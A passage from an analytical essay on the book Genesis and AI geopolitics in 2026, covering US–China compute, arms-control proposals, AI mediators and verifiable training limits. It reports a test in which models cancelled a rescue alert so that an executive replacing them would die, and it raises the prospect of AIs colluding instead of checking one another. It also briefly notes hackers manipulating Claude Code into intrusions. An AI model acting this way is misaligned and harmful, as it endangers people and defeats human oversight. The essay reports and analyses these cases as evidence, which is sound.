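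Hegseth had issued the designations under two different laws, and the courts ruled differently on them. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that one was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order forbidding military contractors from doing any business with the company. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). The majority took seriously the possibility that an overly restricted model might shut down during a military operation.

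On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

The dispute is moderately strong evidence against the fourth outcome. Anthropic says that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and the company could challenge it only in the state's own courts. But the Pentagon didn't get what it wanted either, because Anthropic kept its restrictions. Segal points out that Claude was supporting American operations in Iran even as the Pentagon labelled it a risk. A government that relies on a product it cannot make itself has less power over the supplier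 than its laws suggest.

### How unequal the United States and China are

Uneven adoption would matter most between the two leading AI powers. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimated how much power Horinger could use from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then used Huawei's sales to estimate how many chips it held. Their estimate was the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% (range roughly 3% to 12%) of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Of the other Chinese sites they reviewed, only two seemed likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

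Comparing single sites exaggerates the gap between the countries. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put the capacity of all Chinese data centres at over 24 gigawatts, more than 40% of the US total of 56. These figures measure electrical power and include data centres that do no AI work. China's main problem is chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 4% as much compute as Nvidia. Segal's figures for AI computing clusters in May 2025 fall in between, with 75% of world performance in the United States and 15% in China.

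So far, Chinese models are closer to the American ones than any of these ratios would suggest. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, puts the American lead at nine months, up from three to six months. The compute gap therefore only weakly favours the second outcome, with the United States or an American company as the victor.

Parekh says China is close to the United States in AI because it uses smuggled Nvidia chips, rents Nvidia chips in other countries, and trains on the outputs of American models. In November 2026 Washington and the American laboratories moved to block all three. If these measures hold, the hardware gap should last for some years. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of the fast memory that AI chips need, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028. Washington could narrow the gap by relaxing its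 export rules. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

China has proposed its own export controls in an October draft covering 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Both countries' measures are fairly strong evidence that states are still in charge, because each government is deciding what its companies may sell abroad.

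### Open-weight models, small groups and religions

China's draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, so it would not stop the spread that leads to the sixth outcome. Chinese developers publish many of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Schmidt returns to this danger in *Why Kissinger Worried About AI*, an essay published in TIME in November 2025, two years after Kissinger's death. He points to the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that January. He fears that open models which can also reason and act on their own could give anyone with a laptop the knowledge to make a biological weapon or launch a serious cyberattack. He notes that the nuclear powers agreed to restrict exports of enriched uranium and plutonium, but that no equivalent exists for AI. He imagines an attacker who sets a model to disrupt a city's power grid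 and then cannot stop it.

The real attack in his essay is a poor example of the sixth outcome. Hackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into infiltrating dozens of targets with little human help. But Claude is not an open-weight model, and Anthropic, in which Schmidt discloses an investment, detected and disrupted the campaign. Ferguson says the hackers caught using Claude had Chinese state sponsorship, so they were hardly an independent gang. Still, if they had run a model on their own machines, nobody could have cut them off from it. Ferguson also cites Anthropic's estimate that other models, including open-source ones, would match Mythos within six to 18 months.

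In the sixth outcome that *Genesis* describes, groups have enough AI to administer, provide for and defend themselves. That requires much more than carrying out an attack, so the spread of open-weight models is fairly strong evidence that small groups will become more dangerous, but weak evidence that they will govern anyone. The groups would still depend on large companies to train the models, and those companies could stop publishing them.

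The foreword lists religious groups as a separate outcome, while the essay treats religion as one form that small groups might take. It argues that denomination might come to matter more than citizenship, because Christianity, Islam and Hinduism have been larger and lasted longer than any state. This history shows that religions can hold people's loyalty for a long time. But most believers have lived under states throughout, and the essay gives no reason why AI would change that.

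*Genesis* also retells the story that the Aztecs mistook the Spanish invaders of 1519 for gods, which Michigan Public's *6 unsettling thoughts Google's former CEO has about artificial intelligence* (2025) mentions. The story suggests that people might worship an AI, which is different from the fifth outcome, where an established religion uses AI to govern its members. Events in 2025 and 2026 offer almost no support for that outcome. The closest is Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of May 2026, which Ferguson describes as a warning against building a new Tower of Babel. It shows a church warning its members about AI, but not yet using AI to govern them.

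## Ways to restrain the race: treaties, a US–China deal and AI itself

*Genesis* suggests three ways of restraining the race: an international body that licenses AI production, a protocol between the United States and China, and a set of advanced AIs that act as counterweights and mediators. It does not claim that any of them is sure to work. In a review for The Spectator, *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*, Reiss (2025) quotes the book's view that a balance among competing states would take "a Herculean effort", and that people have a decade "at most" to get things right.

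### An international licensing body

The licensing body would stand above governments. It would license the facilities that produce AI, refine datasets and regulate operations. Mitchell Reiss, a former American diplomat, doubts that states could create it, and asks how it would enforce compliance or punish cheating. He also asks whether a member that wanted to use AI to suppress dissent would automatically share in the benefits. Excluding repressive governments would exclude China and leave one side of the race unlicensed, but admitting them would mean licensing tools of repression.

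Kissinger had explained why such a plan would probably fail. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, he and Allison recall that in 1946 President Truman sent Bernard Baruch to the United Nations with a plan for one international authority to hold all atomic weapons. The Soviet Union rejected it and had its own bomb three years later. Kissinger and Allison conclude that no great power has ever forgone a technology that it feared a rival might use against it. They think proposals for a global body to govern AI repeat the failures of the nuclear era. They do favour an eventual agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the IAEA has a more modest role, inspecting nuclear facilities that states continue to own.

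China and 28 other countries created the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2026, as Tech Policy Press' *The world must decide how to govern AI* reports, while the United States was making its own arrangements without a treaty. The organization cannot license the leading American developers while the United States ignores it.

### A deal between Washington and Beijing

A protocol between the two leading AI powers would need far fewer signatories. The two countries would manage the dangers jointly, and each would presumably have to check the other. Reiss thinks their rivalry makes this unlikely, since Washington is trying to slow China down by denying it advanced chips. He also asks whether other states would accept second place for ever, even if the two agreed.

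Most states have accepted a similar arrangement before. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, and nearly all the others joined anyway, partly in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. But India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built bombs, and North Korea left and built them too. The world has survived these four exceptions, but it might not survive even one country breaking from an AI agreement if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could be catastrophic.

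Kissinger and Allison gave the fullest version of the deal in October 2023. They argue from nuclear history that enemies can find common interests long before they trust each other. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted more countries to have the bomb. Each also worried about rogue actors on the other's territory, so they told each other how they secured their arsenals. Even while competing for an advantage, they agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance, and they banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

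*Genesis* also gives three reasons why the comparison with nuclear arms control fails. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led the nuclear programmes. AI is digital, so nobody can count it the way they could count missiles. And it is advancing too fast for long negotiations. The last difference is the most awkward for the book, because the superpowers took 27 years after Hiroshima to agree their first limits on strategic missiles, and *Genesis* allows ten at most.

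They therefore propose starting small. President Biden and President Xi Jinping would meet privately and tell each other how they judge the risks, what they are doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how they stop their companies from exporting risks. A joint group of scientists would advise them. In Washington, a national commission would propose mandatory safeguards, including tests for extreme risks before a company releases a model. Formal negotiations and the international agency would come later. Like the talks proposed in *The Age of AI*, the early steps need no inspections, so they could not end a race. Biden and Xi did meet that November and agreed to hold talks on AI. Reiss calls the meetings of 2024 "all unproductive".

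Niall Ferguson argued for a US–China deal in his Hoover Institution working paper of June 2026. He argues that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, but that China has reason to talk now because it is behind and fears an American first move. He worries that without talks China may act first, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports as a step towards controlling the island's chip industry. He wants the AI companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. The two governments would then use their joint lead to stop the spread of models as capable as Mythos.

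Ferguson does not explain how to check whether either side complies, and time is already short. Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos in October at the earliest, and that date has passed.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from the same Chinese weakness but reach the opposite conclusion. They say China likes arms control because it would slow the leader while China caught up. They expect that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. They also consider verification almost impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could see. (They note that Claude wrote most of the section containing this argument.) They want the United States to go as fast as possible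 and deny China chips, chipmaking tools and talent.

Their main historical example is Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other parties knew about and did not punish. That supports Reiss's worry about enforcement more than their worry about verification. Their alternative, export controls, also depends on knowing where the chips are. Counting chips with China's cooperation should be easier than tracking them through smugglers and rented data centres without it. But export controls still help if some chips get through, because they only have to slow China down, while one hidden cluster of chips might be enough to defeat a treaty.

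### AI as counterweight and mediator

The most unusual proposal in *Genesis* is to use AI itself to restrain the race. Losey quotes the main passages, from pages 120 to 136, in *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, a favourable 2025 review. *Genesis* predicts several superior AIs rather than a single supreme one, and suggests that these AIs, as "countervailing forces", might keep world affairs in equilibrium better than people can. It holds that some risks in diplomacy and defence can be managed "only by AI itself". It expresses the hope that governments would accept an AI's judgment much as a divorcing couple accepts that it needs a mediator.

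A balance among AIs requires them to fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three AIs settle disputes by majority vote and that each has a 10% chance of being untrustworthy. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that at least two are untrustworthy is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If any flaw would be shared by all three, the chance stays at 10%, so the extra two add no safety. Shared flaws are a serious possibility, since the leading developers train their models in similar ways on overlapping data, and Chinese developers train some of theirs on the outputs of American ones. AIs clever enough to run world affairs might also find it easier to cooperate with one another than to keep each other in check.

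The comparison with divorce does little to show that an AI mediator would be impartial. A couple chooses a mediator whom neither spouse employs, can walk away from the talks, and has a court to fall back on. An AI mediator between Washington and Beijing would probably come from a company in one of the two countries. Even if it had no interests of its own, its makers would, and the other side could not rule out a hidden bias by inspecting it. The mediator would also need the information that each government was hiding and would be least willing to share.

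An AI may also have interests of its own. Friedman's 2025 New York Times column *The one danger that should unite the US and China* describes a test in which researchers told leading models that an executive was about to replace them, and then that the executive was lying unconscious in a server room without enough oxygen. More than half cancelled the rescue alert, although their instructions were to cancel only false alarms. The test was contrived and the models are now old, so it is weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in practice. But it is evidence against the book's hope that AI will transcend self-interest. Losey also repeats Schmidt's story that Kissinger found AI systems could play the board game *Diplomacy* as well as he could. That shows skill at negotiation, but players of *Diplomacy* win partly by betraying their allies.

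The proposal is close to circular, because it relies on an advanced AI that people can already trust to restrain advanced AI that they cannot yet be sure of controlling. *Genesis* says the restraint should be working before the new threats arrive, so people would have to solve the problem of trust early, during a race that the book says puts safety last.

*Genesis* concedes that handing AI this responsibility is a risk, but replies that the traditional methods "require perfection in human performance" and "may be even riskier". It is right to compare the two, because a dangerous option can still be the least dangerous available. But the traditional methods have never required perfection. Kissinger and Allison point to 78 years without a war between great powers, and the people in charge made plenty of mistakes in that time. Machines made mistakes too. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system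 reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, rightly judged that it was a false alarm. Reiss gives luck part of the credit for the world's survival, which is fair, but nobody knows whether an AI would do better.

The reply is strongest where people have no time to act, as in defence against a cyberattack at machine speed, and weak for decisions that can wait a day, as most diplomatic decisions can. Inspectors could avoid much of the circularity by using AI only to search satellite images or computer logs, and then checking its findings against the originals. This more limited role falls well short of letting AI "manage its own emergence", but it fits better with the book's later conclusion, on page 207, that humans should keep "the power of conscious choice".

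### Mundie's adjudicator

After *Genesis* appeared, Mundie tried to turn the idea into a mechanism. In February 2025, according to Marketplace's *Reimagining the long-term alignment of human and AI advancements* (2025), he wanted industry and governments to reach a treaty-like agreement on the use of AI. Friedman's column, which relies heavily on Mundie's thinking, describes a "trust adjudicator" inside every AI system that the United States, China and any willing partners build. MacFie, in *Craig Mundie and Tom Friedman on global AI governance*, quotes a technical explanation from a discussion between the two men. Put together, the accounts give this procedure:

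1. Each country appoints people to enter its rules on its own page of a shared wiki. Countries do not negotiate over one another's rules.
2. The adjudicator wraps around an existing AI. It receives the request and the output that the AI is trying to produce.
3. It applies the rules of the country in which the AI is operating. A Chinese-made artificial hip in an American patient, to adapt Friedman's example, would follow American rules.
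4. If no written law covers the case, it turns to *doxa*, Mundie's term for widely shared beliefs such as honesty and respect for human life.
5. If the output passes, the adjudicator signs it. Otherwise it refuses.

In *An Interview with Craig Mundie*, given that June, Mundie (2025) also listed natural law as a source of rules. He and some colleagues had trained a language model on 200 fables from two countries to teach it elementary moral reasoning, and he told Friedman that this small experiment showed promise. Three working groups, on technology, law and diplomacy, would negotiate the system. Washington and Beijing would then make compliance a condition of trading or connecting with them.

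This approach is attractive because no government has to adopt another's values. But it gives the worst answer to Reiss's question about repressive members, because an adjudicator that applied each country's laws would enforce censorship wherever the law required it. National laws also rarely forbid a state's own spies from attacking foreigners. If a Chinese agency used an AI in China to break into an American power grid, Chinese rules might allow the output while American rules would forbid it, and the accounts do not explain which would prevail.

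Another gap matters more for the race. The adjudicator checks what an AI produces for its users but doesn't limit how capable an AI anyone may train. A laboratory could develop a superintelligence without installing the adjudicator, and anyone running an open-weight model could remove it. It might work as a safety standard for products that cross borders, but as arms control it limits the wrong thing, output instead of capability. Friedman admits that the whole effort "may be impossible".

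### Limits that inspectors could check

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, limit the training instead. Their draft treaty, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines a two-power deal with a licensing body. The United States and China form an executive council, each with a veto, and a technical body does the daily work. The main limits depend on the number of arithmetic operations used in training:

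| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The draft bans further training above 10²³ operations for models that already exist. Developers must show their code and data to the technical body before a monitored run, and may use only methods on an approved list.

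To enforce these numbers, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be kept in a declared facility. Governments have 120 days to find and register these groups, must update the register every 90 days, and must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips.

The limit of 16 chips follows from their speed. One H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations a second, so 16 perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At full speed they would need a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared group could therefore break the rules, but only slowly, unless they secretly linked many such groups. This partly answers Dodge and Hochberg, because inspectors can count chips, read training code and measure how long the machines run, even though they cannot see what a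 model will be used for.

Better algorithms are the main threat to the scheme. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it. They would therefore ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to check on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it. Verifying such a ban would be much harder and much more intrusive than counting chips.

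Scher and colleagues give a definite answer to Reiss's question about punishment: diplomacy and sanctions first, then action to disrupt the project. At that point the treaty relies on the same kind of threat as deterrence by sabotage, although with agreed rules about what justifies it. They admit that their plan would give up the American lead, could leak secrets and might fail against a covert state project. They also say that the political will for it does not exist. The proposed limit of 10²⁴ operations is very low by current standards. It is a hundredth of 10²⁶, the figure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed under.

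### What governments have agreed so far

Governments have made statements of intent and started to set up a channel for talks, but they have not accepted any specific limit that others can verify.

| Date | Step | Type | How others would detect a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi agree that humans must control nuclear weapons | Statement | No method announced |
| September 2026 | The United States and China agree on an AI dialogue and an incident line | Channel | Only by learning of an incident that the other side did not report |
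| November 2026 | Trump and Xi agree that humans should be involved in military AI decisions | Spoken understanding | No method announced |
| November 2026 | Britain proposes the Manchester Compact | Proposed principles | Would include independent checks, still to be defined |

The 2024 statement partly achieves the public commitment that Schmidt had wanted from the nuclear powers, since two of the nine made it to each other. Reiss thought it fell "miles short" of what the danger required. Both governments also gave up little by making it, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine control its arsenal.

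At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. Former American officials said such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). China could learn the same about the United States, so both sides have reason to attend but say little.

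The September summit in Washington produced the dialogue and the incident line but no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), nearly match, but the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese one calls it AI. Berkowitz (2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) points out that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the line or what each side would have to report. On 12 November the governments were still developing the line (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*). They also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models.

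With a working hotline, a government that suspected sabotage after a failed training run could still ask about it before retaliating. It would have to decide whether to believe the answer, but the call would give it time, which Kissinger and Schmidt had wanted from diplomacy since their first book together.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described their understanding on military AI in two ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A drone that chose its own target in a skirmish would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the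 talks contained the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it would work.

Even strict compliance with the understanding might change little. The American commander said a human made every final decision in the bombing of Iran. If so, the strike on the school in Minab would have satisfied the rule. The understanding also conflicts with the idea of AI mediators, because it keeps people involved in decisions that *Genesis* considers giving to machines. It did not limit the competition either. In the week of the summit, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead.

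On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Independent checks could make the compact more than a statement if the members agreed who would carry them out and what they could inspect. Trump and Xi are due to meet sooner, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
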